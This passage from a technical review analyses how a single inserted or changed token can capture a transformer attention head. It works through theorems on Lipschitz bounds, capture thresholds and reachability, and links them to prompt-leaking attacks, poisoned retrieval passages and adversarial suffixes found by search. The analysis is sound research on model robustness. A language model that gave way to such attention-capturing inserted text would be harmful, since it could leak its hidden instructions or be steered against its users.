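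A head can be steep even when its softmax is flat. When the weights are equal, the softmax's steepness is only $1/n$, but $\lVert X\rVert^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$ if all the token vectors lie along one line, and the factors of $n$ then cancel. For the zero query with two opposite groups of tokens, for example, the weights are equal but the slope is about $\lVert A\rVert R^2$.

Concentrated attention is also somewhat sensitive to its inputs. The term $\lVert P\rVert$ is 1 when all weights are equal, but it reaches $\sqrt n$ when every position gives all its weight to the same token. In that case the weights hardly respond to small changes, but every output still changes with that token's value.

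In the worst case, the bound by Yudin and colleagues grows in proportion to $n$, faster than the one by Castin and colleagues. Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on 5,000 images in ViT-L, which splits each image into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. Their bound was clearly the tightest, because the actual attention weights were far enough from the worst case to make up for the faster growth. The comparison covers only image models, so it doesn't show how much the bound improves on the others for long texts. Yudin and colleagues also use the softmax term in a training penalty, JaSMin.

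### Newer language models

Jaca and colleagues measured the attention Jacobian in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The Jacobian's norm was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly like $\sqrt n$, faster than in BERT on text. They found qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

Jaca and colleagues attribute the growth to the product of inputs inside the scores, but the value term alone could also produce it. If one token takes a fixed share of the attention at most positions, moving that token shifts most of the outputs at once, and the combined change grows like $\sqrt n$. Many language models give the first token a large share of the attention in many heads, a pattern called an attention sink. Jaca and colleagues did not measure the terms separately, so it is not clear which explanation is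 right.

They measured how spread out the attention is using entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight. Across heads and layers, the entropy was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum. They conclude that attention stays away from the concentrated state in which the softmax output barely changes with its inputs.

That conclusion is fair, but entropy is a poor measure of how steep the softmax is. Suppose a position can attend to 1,000 tokens. If one token has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.6 of the maximum and the steepness is about 0.25. If 63 tokens share all the weight equally, the entropy is the same, but the steepness is only about 0.016. Both cases fall in the middle of the measured range. The two largest weights at each position would have been more informative.

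### From the worst case to an ordinary prompt

Attention can be much steeper at one input than at another with the same length and radius. If a sequence consists of $n$ copies of one vector and the value matrix is the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, whatever $n$ and $R$ are. Castin and colleagues give this example to show that their lower bound describes only the worst case. If $A$ has a suitable negative eigenvalue and the vectors lie along the corresponding eigenvector, reversing one of them raises the constant to at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$.

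Some of the steepest inputs may also be impossible to produce from text. Castin and colleagues built their vectors directly and did not look for texts that produce them. In the construction with a positive eigenvalue, the lone token's vector is twice as long as the others. RMSNorm with the same scale for every entry gives all vectors practically the same length, so it would not produce this input. The construction with opposite vectors doesn't have that problem, but someone would still have to find tokens that produce such vectors after several layers.

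A worst-case Lipschitz constant gives a useful bound only for small input changes. Attention averages the values, so the output at one position can never move by more than $2R\lVert W_V\rVert$, however much the input changes. With $\lVert A\rVert R^2=100$, the Lipschitz bound for one position is $201\lVert W_V\rVert$ times the size of the input change, which is tighter only if the input moves by less than about 1% of $R$. Replacing one word with another usually moves a vector much further than that, in which case the Lipschitz bound adds nothing to the averaging bound.

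The local Lipschitz constant at an actual prompt is more informative, but it still measures only the effect of the most effective small change. Brau and colleagues note that such perturbations take little compute to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A steep direction is therefore a poor predictor of what a typo or a harmless rewording will do, and it matters more when someone is searching for it.

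The measurements at different lengths don't cover inserted tokens either, because Castin and colleagues compared separate passages. Growth like $n^{1/4}$ therefore doesn't measure how far the output moves when one token is inserted into a passage of 100.

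## What an inserted token does to one attention head

The effect of an inserted token on one attention head follows an exact formula. Take a position with attention scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, attention weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and output $o$, and let $Z=e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}$. Suppose the inserted token has score $s$ at this position and value $v$. Its exponential joins the sum under the softmax, so its weight is

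$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s}}{Z+e^{s}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\ln Z)}} .$$

The second form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, evaluated at $s-\ln Z$. The existing tokens keep their exponentials but now divide them by $Z+e^s$ instead of $Z$, so every existing weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-\alpha$. The new output is

$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad o'-o=\alpha\,(v-o).$$

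*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this formula for prefix tuning, which adapts a trained model by adding a few learned vectors to the keys and values of each attention layer. The formula also covers several inserted tokens at once, with $\alpha$ as their combined weight and $v$ as the average of their values, weighted as if they were the only tokens.

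In the three-token example from the first section, $Z$ is 11.11 and $\ln Z$ is 2.41. A fourth token with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.831. The old weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 fall to 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015, in the same proportions as before. If the new token's value is (−1, 0), the output moves from (0.755, 0.335) to (−0.703, 0.057). Even with a value of (0, 0), the new token would shrink the output to about a sixth of its original length.

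The formula assumes that the existing queries, keys and values stay the same. This is true in the first layer, except that tokens after the insertion shift by one position, which can change their scores. In later layers the existing vectors may already have changed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that learned prefixes considerably alter the attention patterns of deep language models, although within a single head a prefix cannot change the proportions among the existing weights. Under a causal mask, the formula applies only to positions after the inserted token, since earlier positions can't attend to it.

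### The score needed to capture a head

An inserted token gets half the attention when its score equals $\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the existing scores. If all $n$ existing scores are 0, then $Z=n$ and the threshold is $\ln n$. For the token to get 99% of the attention, the exponential of its score must be $99Z$, so its score must be about 4.6 above $\ln Z$.

| Existing tokens, all with score 0 | Score for half the weight | Score for 99% | Score for half, shared by ten equal tokens |
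|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 11.5 |

Making the text a thousand times longer raises the threshold by only 6.9 points. Whether a token can reach such scores depends on the lengths of the queries and keys. If both have 64 entries of typical size 1, their lengths are about 8, and a key that points in the same direction as the query scores 8. That is enough to take half the attention from 1,000 tokens but not from a million. Trained models can have much larger scores. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 for $R^2\gamma$ in BERT and GPT-2 is far above every threshold in the table, but it describes vectors along one favourable direction, and real tokens may not lie along it.

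Inserting ten tokens with equal scores lowers the threshold by $\ln 10$, about 2.3, because together they receive as much attention as one token with a score 2.3 higher. A long insertion can draw substantial attention even without a score advantage. If a thousand tokens are added to a thousand existing ones and all have a score of 0, the inserted tokens receive half the attention.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of prefix tuning on large models to this competition. The longer the prefix is relative to the input, the less influence the input has, and vice versa. They added the learned contribution outside the softmax, where it takes no weight from the input. In tests with few training examples, this design beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six settings. It also replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible learned matrix, so the gain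 can't be attributed solely to removing the competition.

### When an existing token already has a high score

Suppose 999 of the 1,000 existing tokens have a score of 0 and the other has a score of 10. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so $Z$ is about 23,025 and the threshold rises from 6.9 to 10.04. An inserted token with a score of 6.9, which would take half the attention if all existing scores were 0, now gets about 4%. If the highest existing score were 5 instead of 10, the threshold would rise only to 7.05. In general, $\ln Z$ is at least the highest existing score and at most $\ln n$ above it, so an inserted token needs a score at least as high as the highest existing score to take half the attention.

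The existing token with a score of 10 has 95.7% of the weight before the insertion. In many language models, such a token would be an attention sink, whose value contributes little, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the other 999 tokens. An inserted token with a score of 6.9 gets about as much weight as those 999 tokens together. If its value is similar in size to their average, it supplies about half of the head's output. A sink therefore makes it harder for an inserted token to take most of the attention weight, but no harder for it to determine most of the output's content. Because the sink also keeps the output small, the effect on the model depends on how strongly later layers respond to a small change.

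Ordinary variation among the existing scores matters less. If they are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the threshold for a long text is about 0.5 above $\ln n$.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports scores from real attacks, in which a user's query gets an application to reveal its hidden instructions. Most scores were negative, both for tokens in the attacking query and for those in the instructions meant to prevent the leak. The attacking tokens had non-negative scores slightly more often, and those scores were slightly higher on average. The paper argues that the softmax turns this small advantage into a much larger gap in attention weights.

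As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose 6% of the attacking tokens have a score of 2, 4% of the defensive tokens have a score of 1, and all the others have scores so far below zero that they get almost no weight. An average attacking token then gets about four times as much weight as an average defensive one. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so the negative scores matter here only because they are far enough below the others to leave few tokens with significant weight.

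A similar pattern appears in systems that search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) examined attacks in which someone had planted a passage in the collection, and found that a few tokens, concentrated in the planted passages, received disproportionately high attention. This fits capture by a few high-scoring tokens, but the comparison covers only successful attacks, and a model that bases its answer on a passage would probably attend to it strongly even if nobody had planted it.

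### A large effect without a steep slope

The derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to the inserted token's score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most $\tfrac14$. At the threshold, raising the score by one point raises the token's weight from 0.50 to 0.73. When the weight is already 0.99, another point raises it only to 0.996. The output changes by at most a quarter of the distance between $v$ and $o$ for each point of score.

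The unbounded slopes that Kim and colleagues found come from very large keys and values, not from this curve. An insertion can have a large effect even without such large keys and values, because it raises the token's weight from 0 to $\alpha$ in a single step, however gentle the curve is in between. The effect is large when $\alpha$ is large and $v$ is far from the old output.

As a result, attention can be insensitive to small changes in a prompt's vectors and still change greatly when someone inserts a token. In one example, the input is 1,000 copies of the vector $-Ru$, the value matrix is the identity, and the score matrix $A$ multiplies $u$ by $-\gamma$, with $R^2\gamma=5$. The local Lipschitz constant at this input is exactly 1. If someone inserts a token with the opposite vector, $Ru$, its score at every existing position is 10 points higher than the other tokens' scores, so it gets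 95.7% of the weight there. The output at each existing position moves from $-Ru$ to $0.91Ru$, almost the full width of the ball that contains the vectors.

An attacker who inserts ordinary text can't choose the score and the value separately, because the same token vector produces both, through $W_K$ and $W_V$, in every head. In the version of prefix tuning that He and colleagues describe, training instead sets each head's keys and values directly. Wang and colleagues use a version in which one vector determines both, and they note a conflict between attracting attention through the key and pushing the output in a useful direction through the value. Real tokens are restricted further, because their vectors must come from the embedding table and the layers before the head.

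### Measuring an insertion as a movement of mass

The ordinary Lipschitz constant doesn't cover insertions, but the Wasserstein distance can compare texts of different lengths because it treats each text as a distribution of mass. Castin and colleagues mainly use a version that squares each distance the mass travels, averages the squares weighted by mass, and takes the square root.

An inserted token takes $1/(n+1)$ of the mass from the existing ones. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius $R$, this mass travels at most $2R$, the ball's diameter. The mean squared distance is then at most $(2R)^2/(n+1)$, and the Wasserstein distance is at most

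$$\frac{2R}{\sqrt{n+1}} .$$

In *Understanding the Regularity of Self-Attention with Optimal Transport*, the first version of their paper, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) call $R=20$ realistic for a trained image transformer. At that radius, inserting a token into a sequence of 1,000 moves the distribution by at most 1.26, about 3% of the ball's diameter of 40.

A Lipschitz constant for this distance bounds how far the outputs move, but the known constant for dot-product attention is exponential in $\lVert A\rVert R^2$. Any two outputs differ by at most $2R\lVert W_V\rVert$, so the bound is informative only when it is smaller than that. This requires a sequence of around 870 tokens if $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ is 1, about 124 billion if it is 5, and more than $10^{178}$ if it is 100.

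The insertion formula gives a better limit. No score can exceed $B=\lVert A\rVert R^2$ in absolute value, so the worst case has every existing score at $-B$ and the inserted token's score at $B$. Its weight is then

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-2B}} .$$

For $B=5$, this falls below 1% at about 2.2 million tokens, long before the Wasserstein guarantee becomes informative. But for $B=100$, it is practically 100% at any possible context length.

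Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, had already proved a bound for a single query attending to two sequences of different lengths. The bound uses the unsquared Wasserstein distance, under which an insertion moves the sequence by at most $2R/(n+1)$, or 0.04 for $R=20$ and 1,000 tokens. Its constant contains the steepness of $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the smallest value of $e^{\text{score}}$, so it again grows exponentially with $B$ when scores range from $-B$ to $B$. *$L^2$ over Wasserstein* (2026) studies attention as a continuous flow of tokens on a sphere, and its constant still contains $e^{2\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores.

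The exponential disappears in L2 self-attention, which scores tokens by distance. For a simple version without learned matrices, Vuckovic and colleagues prove a bound that covers sequences of different lengths and vectors of any size. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the shorter length. The constant doesn't depend on $R$, but it is large, about 3,700 for 64-dimensional vectors and 1,000 tokens.

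### The word "not"

Vuckovic and colleagues apply their bound to a failure in which an inserted word changes a model's output too little. Earlier researchers had found that language models often fill in "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of ..." and "A beagle is not a type of ...". Vuckovic and colleagues hypothesize that attention is so smooth that inserting "not" barely changes the vectors, so the last step of the model can't distinguish the two sentences. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), an earlier version of the work, proposes testing this by predicting the distance between the vectors with and without "not".

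An upper bound on the change can't establish this, especially when the bound is far larger than any possible change. The insertion formula offers more specific explanations. The word "not" may get little weight at the blank, its value may be close to the old output, or the head's output may change but later layers may not use the difference. Measuring $\alpha$ and $v-o$ in each head could distinguish these cases.

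### Duplicated tokens and causal attention

Castin and colleagues also looked for inputs where changing the number of tokens makes attention less stable. Repeating an entire text has no effect on a head without position information, because the copies of each token split its original attention weight. The Wasserstein distance between the original and repeated inputs is zero because their distributions are identical. But the copies can then move separately, and for some inputs, moving them apart changes the output more than any equally small movement of the original tokens. Castin and colleagues call this mass splitting. They proved that, when the value matrix is the identity, splitting just one token into two equal halves is enough to produce the strongest such change.

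This result has limited relevance to adversarial suffixes, which have to affect the positions after them. When two copies move by the same small amount in opposite directions, their effects through keys and values cancel almost exactly at every other position. The remaining effect comes from the change in the copies' queries, which alters only their own outputs.

Inserting a second copy of a single token with attention weight $w$ gives each copy weight $w/(1+w)$. If the token had half the attention, the two copies together get two thirds.

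For causal attention, the distance between an input and the same input with a token inserted is infinite, because mass can't move between positions. Castin and colleagues give each token a position between 0 and 1. Two tokens have positions ½ and 1, with half the mass at each, while three have positions ⅓, ⅔ and 1, with a third at each. Keeping the old positions and placing the new token between them still gives an infinite distance, because the mass at each old position falls from ½ to ⅓.

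If mass could move between positions, masked attention would have no finite Lipschitz constant, even for vectors in a small ball. The mask is all or nothing, so a token that moves from just before a query to just after it loses all its weight there, however short the move. But the mask hides nothing from the last position, so both the insertion formula and the single-query bound of Vuckovic and colleagues apply there as long as the query stays the same.

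## Theorems on how much one or a few tokens can change

One theorem about transformers shows that changing a single token in a long text barely affects the output. Another, about random attention layers, shows that changing one token can alter a large part of the output, even when there are many other tokens. A result from control theory shows that the influence of inserted tokens can grow in proportion to their number. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how large attention scores can get.

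### One changed token among many

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a bound for transformers whose weights stay fixed as the input length $n$ grows. Replacing one symbol, other than the last, changes the output at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$.

The proof starts with a limit on attention weights. The token vectors have bounded length, so every score lies between $-B$ and $B$ for some number $B$. As in the worst case for an inserted token, a token's weight is then at most

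$$\frac{e^{B}}{e^{B}+(n-1)e^{-B}}\le\frac{e^{2B}}{n-1}.$$

In the first layer, the replaced token's own vector changes by a fixed amount. The other positions give that token a weight of order $1/n$, so their vectors change by order $1/n$. In the second layer, the replaced token contributes a change of order $1/n$ to each other position because its weight is still of order $1/n$. The remaining tokens get nearly all the weight, but each has changed only by order $1/n$, so their combined contribution is also of order $1/n$. The change stays of this order in every later layer, because each layer multiplies the constant by a fixed factor and the number of layers doesn't depend on $n$.

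The published proof doesn't account for the fact that replacing a token also changes the attention weights. Accounting for this only makes the constant larger, because the replaced token's weight can change by at most $e^{2B}/(n-1)$ and the other scores shift by order $1/n$.

Even with $B=100$, at the low end of the estimates for BERT and GPT-2, that constant is so large that no realistic text is long enough for the lemma to rule anything out.

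Hahn points out that an argument similar to the lemma's also works for convolutional networks of fixed depth that average over the whole input. Recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and keep updating an internal state, are different because one token can change that state permanently.

Hahn used the lemma to show that transformers have trouble with PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit changes the correct answer but moves the output by only order $1/n$. A transformer may still answer correctly, but its confidence must fall toward chance as the strings get longer.

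Hahn also studied hard attention, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. Softmax attention approaches this as the differences between scores grow, and the $1/n$ limit then disappears. For example, one head can check whether a string consists only of 1s by attending to any 0, so a single 0 among a million 1s reverses the answer.

For hard attention, Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the input symbols, say 10%, can always make the output depend on only a bounded number of the remaining ones, however long the input is. In the proof, Hahn chooses symbols that get high scores from several heads at once, so that those heads attend to almost nothing else, and repeats this layer by layer. Hahn describes this as capturing the transformer's attention, an early theoretical version of the attention-capture account. However, 10% of a long text is many tokens, and real attention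 is only sometimes close to hard.

### Larger scores and normalization

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, looked for ways around Hahn's lemma. One test case is FIRST, the task of telling whether a string begins with a 1. They built a transformer in which a special token's attention score is $c$ for the first symbol and 0 for everything else. The first symbol's attention weight is then $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$. With $c=5$, this is 0.60 for 100 tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.015 for 10,000. The answer is always right because the other tokens have values of zero, but the confidence shrinks along with the weight.

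In a trained model, the other tokens' values are rarely exactly zero. If the example allows nonzero values, the other tokens can together outweigh the first symbol unless $c$ is greater than $\ln(n-1)$. This is the capture threshold, the score a token needs to get half the attention weight, and a useful token has to reach it just as an attacker's does. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on short strings and tested them on strings of length 1,000. Models trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing.

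To fix this, they multiply every score by $\log n$. With $c=1$, the first symbol's weight becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which is more than half at any length. The models then classified the long strings perfectly, whatever length they had trained on. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the change raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translated longer ones. It had no significant effect when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

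The lemma doesn't apply under this scaling because the scores are no longer bounded as $n$ grows. The scaling would presumably also help an attacker's token keep its weight in a long text.

Softmax attention still has trouble with long inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites a published softmax network that finds the highest-priority item in only 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items. Spread-out attention is only part of the reason. In a replication of that network, giving all the weight to the highest-scoring item raised the success rate only from 17.6% to 36.3%, so the learned scores must often have favoured the wrong item.

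Hahn's lemma also assumes that the operations between attention layers are Lipschitz. Layer normalization is Lipschitz only if it adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance. Chiang and Cholak use layer normalization with $\varepsilon=0$ in a final layer that keeps only the model's output $s$ and its negative, and sets all other entries to zero. Normalization scales this vector to a fixed length however small $s$ is, so even an output of order $1/n$ becomes a confident answer.

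Real models do add the constant $\varepsilon$. With 16 entries and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, normalization turns an $s$ of 0.1 into 2.82, close to the maximum of 2.83, but an $s$ of 0.001 into only 0.31. The lemma therefore still applies to real models, but its constant is much larger than it would be without normalization.

### Functions that transformers learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that Lipschitz bounds like Hahn's lemma underestimate what transformers can learn. The bounds suggest that FIRST should be hard, but transformers learn it well. Theories about what transformers can represent instead overestimate what they can learn. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that solves PARITY at every length, but neither they nor others could get one to learn it.

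Hahn and Rofin's explanation uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that flip the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. It is $n$ for PARITY and 1 for FIRST. They prove that if a function's average sensitivity is close to $n$, tiny random changes to the parameters of any transformer that computes it will substantially change the model's output on long inputs. Training is unlikely to find such parameters or stay near them.

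*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) adds that sensitive functions occupy a vanishingly small region of the parameter space. A transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function with low sensitivity on at least some strings, and the paper proves that functions without such strings are unlearnable.

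Low average sensitivity doesn't protect a model against an attacker, who can look for the exceptional tokens and inputs that an average hides. FIRST has a low average sensitivity, but changing the first bit always flips the answer. Transformers are also good at learning MAJORITY, the task of telling whether more than half the bits are 1s. For most long strings, no single-bit change flips the answer, but when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal, about half of all such changes do.

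### Word sensitivity in random layers

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, study the most effective change to a single token. For a layer $\varphi$ and an input $X$, they define word sensitivity as

$$S_\varphi(X)=\sup_{i,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert\le\sqrt d}\frac{\lVert\varphi(X^i(\Delta))-\varphi(X)\rVert}{\lVert\varphi(X)\rVert},$$

where $X^i(\Delta)$ is the input after adding the vector $\Delta$ to token $i$. Every token vector has $d$ entries and length $\sqrt d$, so the change can be as long as the token's vector itself.

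They compare two kinds of layer, both with random weights. A fully connected layer has no attention and takes in all $nd$ numbers at once. Its word sensitivity is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the whole input has norm $\sqrt{nd}$, a change of norm $\sqrt d$ is a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of that, and the layer passes the change on in roughly the same proportion. To keep the effect from shrinking as $n$ grows, one has to change a fixed share of all the tokens. Stacking $L$ layers multiplies the bound by a factor exponential in $L$, but in simulations with two, four and eight layers the sensitivity still fell quickly as $n$ grew.

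The attention layer computes

$$\varphi(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XWX^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)X,$$

where the entries of $W$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. This makes a typical score about 1 in size. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with high probability, the word sensitivity of this layer stays above a positive constant for every input, as long as $d/\log^4 d$ is at least proportional to $n$. The proof finds a change to token $i$ that makes many other tokens attend to it:

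1. For any set of tokens, some vector $\delta$ of length at most $\sqrt d$ has a dot product of order $d/\sqrt n$ with a fixed share of them.
2. A random $W$ roughly preserves the length of $\delta$, so some change to token $i$ gives it scores of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at a fixed share of the positions. The condition on $d$ makes these scores at least of order $\log^2 d$. There are two such changes, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, which are far apart.
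3. Scores of this size are well above the threshold for capturing a head, so many positions give nearly all their weight to token $i$.
4. The output at those positions is then almost exactly the vector of the changed token, $x_i+\Delta_1$ or $x_i+\Delta_2$. These two vectors are far apart, so at least one of them must be far from the original output.

Bombari and Mondelli consider the condition on $d$ reasonable because context lengths tend to be smaller than embedding dimensions. BERT-Base, for example, takes up to 512 tokens and has embedding vectors with 768 entries. But $\log^4 768$ is about 1,950, and whether BERT-Base meets the condition depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't give. Many current models accept far more tokens than their embedding vectors have entries.

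The condition covers the worst case, in which the tokens point in unrelated directions and no single key can score highly with many of them. The score one key can reach with every token is then about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is only 1.2 for a full BERT-Base input, far below the capture threshold of $\ln 512$, or 6.2. If all the tokens share a direction, one vector can score about $\sqrt d$ with every one of them, or about 28 for BERT-Base, which is enough to capture attention at any realistic length.

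Real embeddings seem closer to this favourable case. Bombari and Mondelli took BERT-Base embeddings of film reviews and random attention weights, and used gradient ascent to search for the most effective change. The word sensitivity stayed above 1 even for long inputs. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with ReLU, the sensitivity was lower and seemed to fall with length.

They also tested the trained BERT-Base model on a text of about 200 tokens, moving the vector of the 42nd token in a direction that the heads of the first layer respond to strongly. The vectors in the text changed a lot after the first layer, and the change grew in deeper layers. This suggests that the mechanism persists after training, although the test covered only one text and one token.

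The theorem allows any vector within the length limit, while an attacker who types text can only choose from the embedding table. The length limit also excludes most word replacements, because two unrelated vectors of length $\sqrt d$ are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. So the theorem doesn't measure how much replacing a word can change the output, and it doesn't cover insertions. But its mechanism, a single key that many queries attend to strongly, would work just as well for an inserted token.

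Bombari and Mondelli regard high word sensitivity as an advantage. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a film review is positive, and changing "positive" to "negative" has to reverse the answer. They prove that if a simple classifier on top of a random fully connected layer couldn't already tell apart two texts that differ in one word, training it on one text makes it give the other nearly the same label, even when the correct label is the opposite. In their experiments, a classifier on top of random attention could learn the difference. A transformer in which no single token could change the output much would be hard to attack through a single token, but it would be bad at following instructions.

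### What a few inserted tokens can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system with chosen inputs. The user chooses $k$ tokens, and the other input tokens are fixed. An output is reachable if some choice of the $k$ tokens produces it.

Their theorem concerns a single attention layer and follows from the insertion formula. As before, $o$ is the old output at a given position and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the existing scores. Suppose each control token has a score of at most $B$ and a value of length at most $v_{\max}$. If the exponentials of the control tokens' scores add up to $E$, the new output is

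$$\frac{Z}{Z+E}\,o+\frac{E}{Z+E}\,v,$$

where $v$ is the weighted average of the control tokens' values. To reach a target, the second term has to cancel the part of the first that is perpendicular to the target. Call that part of the old output $o_\perp$. The two denominators are the same, so cancelling requires $Z\lVert o_\perp\rVert\le E\,v_{\max}$. Since $E$ is at most $ke^B$, the target is out of reach whenever

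$$\lVert o_\perp\rVert>\frac{k\,e^{B}\,v_{\max}}{Z}.$$

The right side is linear in $k$, even though the control tokens' share of the attention levels off as it approaches 1. This is because control tokens both add their own contribution and shrink the existing one.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 given tokens with scores of 0, and no value vector is longer than 1. If control tokens can also score no higher than 0, ten of them can cancel a perpendicular part of length at most 0.01. If they can score 5, the limit rises to 1.48, which excludes nothing because no output can be longer than 1. With the much larger scores that seem possible in trained models, even one control token makes the bound vacuous.

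The theorem can prove that a target is unreachable, but not that it is reachable. It also requires an exact output vector at every given position, whereas an attacker can change the next word just by making a different token the most likely one.

### How the theorems fit together

| Theorem | Change to the input | Largest score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn | Replace one token | Fixed as $n$ grows | Order $1/n$ at any other position |
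| Bombari and Mondelli, fully connected layer | Move one token's vector | No attention | At most order $1/\sqrt n$ of the whole output |
| Bombari and Mondelli, attention layer | Move one token's vector | At least order $\log^2 d$, with $d$ larger than $n$ | A constant share of the whole output |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Insert $k$ tokens | $B$, at a given length | Can cancel at most $k\,e^B v_{\max}/Z$ |

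Each result depends on how the largest available score compares with the logarithm of the context length. Hahn holds the scores fixed and lets the text grow, so the capture threshold eventually exceeds every available score. Bombari and Mondelli let the embedding dimension grow faster than the text, which keeps the available scores above the threshold. Bhargava and colleagues keep everything fixed, so their bound can be strict or rule out nothing, depending on $B$ and $Z$.

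Part of the apparent conflict also arises because Hahn's limit of order $1/n$ is for one position, while word sensitivity covers the whole output. Under Hahn's assumptions, the replaced token's position changes by a fixed amount and the other $n-1$ positions change by order $1/n$ each. The total change then has roughly constant length, while the whole output normally has length of order $\sqrt n$. The word sensitivity is therefore of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same as for a fully connected layer.

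So attention is unusually sensitive to a single token only when that token can score more than about $\ln n$ above the rest. The attention-capture account depends on attackers being able to find such tokens, and the theorems don't settle whether they can.

### Experiments on Falcon and Llama

Bhargava and colleagues also tested three whole language models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. They took short passages from Wikipedia articles and searched for up to ten control tokens that, when placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They used a greedy search for strings of up to three tokens and GCG, the method behind many adversarial suffixes, for strings of four to ten.

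| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 control tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | At least 97% in all models |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | At least 85% in all models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.43% in Falcon-7b |

The 97% figure comes from 5,000 passages, but it is the least surprising of the three because the true next token is often already likely. The figure for the 75 most likely tokens comes from only 25 passages. Targets from the whole ranking are the hardest test, and the search failed to reach more than half of them. Still, four or fewer control tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, the number of control tokens needed hardly depended on how unlikely the target was at first.

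All of these shares are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable string exists. But the passages for the true-next-token test were only 8 to 32 tokens long. Ten control tokens make up 24% to 56% of such an input, so they could have had a large influence without unusually high scores. The experiments don't show how well ten tokens would work in front of a text of several thousand tokens.

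The experiments also don't distinguish between the two accounts of attacks. Bhargava and colleagues recorded only whether the output changed, not which tokens the model attended to. A model without attention might have been just as easy to steer.

Later work paints a less favourable picture of control through prompts. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey a field that has grown quickly since 2023. Within it, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a way to estimate what a user can reach in a conversation with any generative model, without knowing how the model works. They sample many user inputs and record some property of the replies, such as their length or formality. If they sort the replies into $N$ categories, then

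$$\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples are enough to find every category that has a probability of at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$. For ten categories, $p=0.05$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 104 samples.

Cheng and colleagues found that current language and image models are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks, and that the results depend heavily on the set-up. This is compatible with the high success rates on Falcon and Llama, because full controllability means that a user can reach every value in some range from every starting point. Random sampling also shows only what ordinary prompts do, and would almost certainly miss a meaningless string that only an optimizer can find.

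### Limits on learned prompts

In prompt tuning, the added vectors are learned in training instead of taken from the embedding table, so they are less constrained than real text. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, use Lipschitz bounds to show that even these prompts can make a fixed transformer memorize only a limited number of question-answer pairs. If each question and answer has $m$ tokens and the prompt has $m_p$, the number of pairs can grow no faster than in proportion to $m_p/m$.

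The proof idea is a counting argument. If the transformer is Lipschitz, two prompts that are nearly the same must lead to nearly the same answers. In a bounded region, the number of prompts that differ enough to change the answers grows exponentially with the number of prompt tokens. The number of possible lists of answers grows exponentially with their total length. Each list needs its own prompt, so the total length of the answers can't keep growing faster than the length of the prompt.

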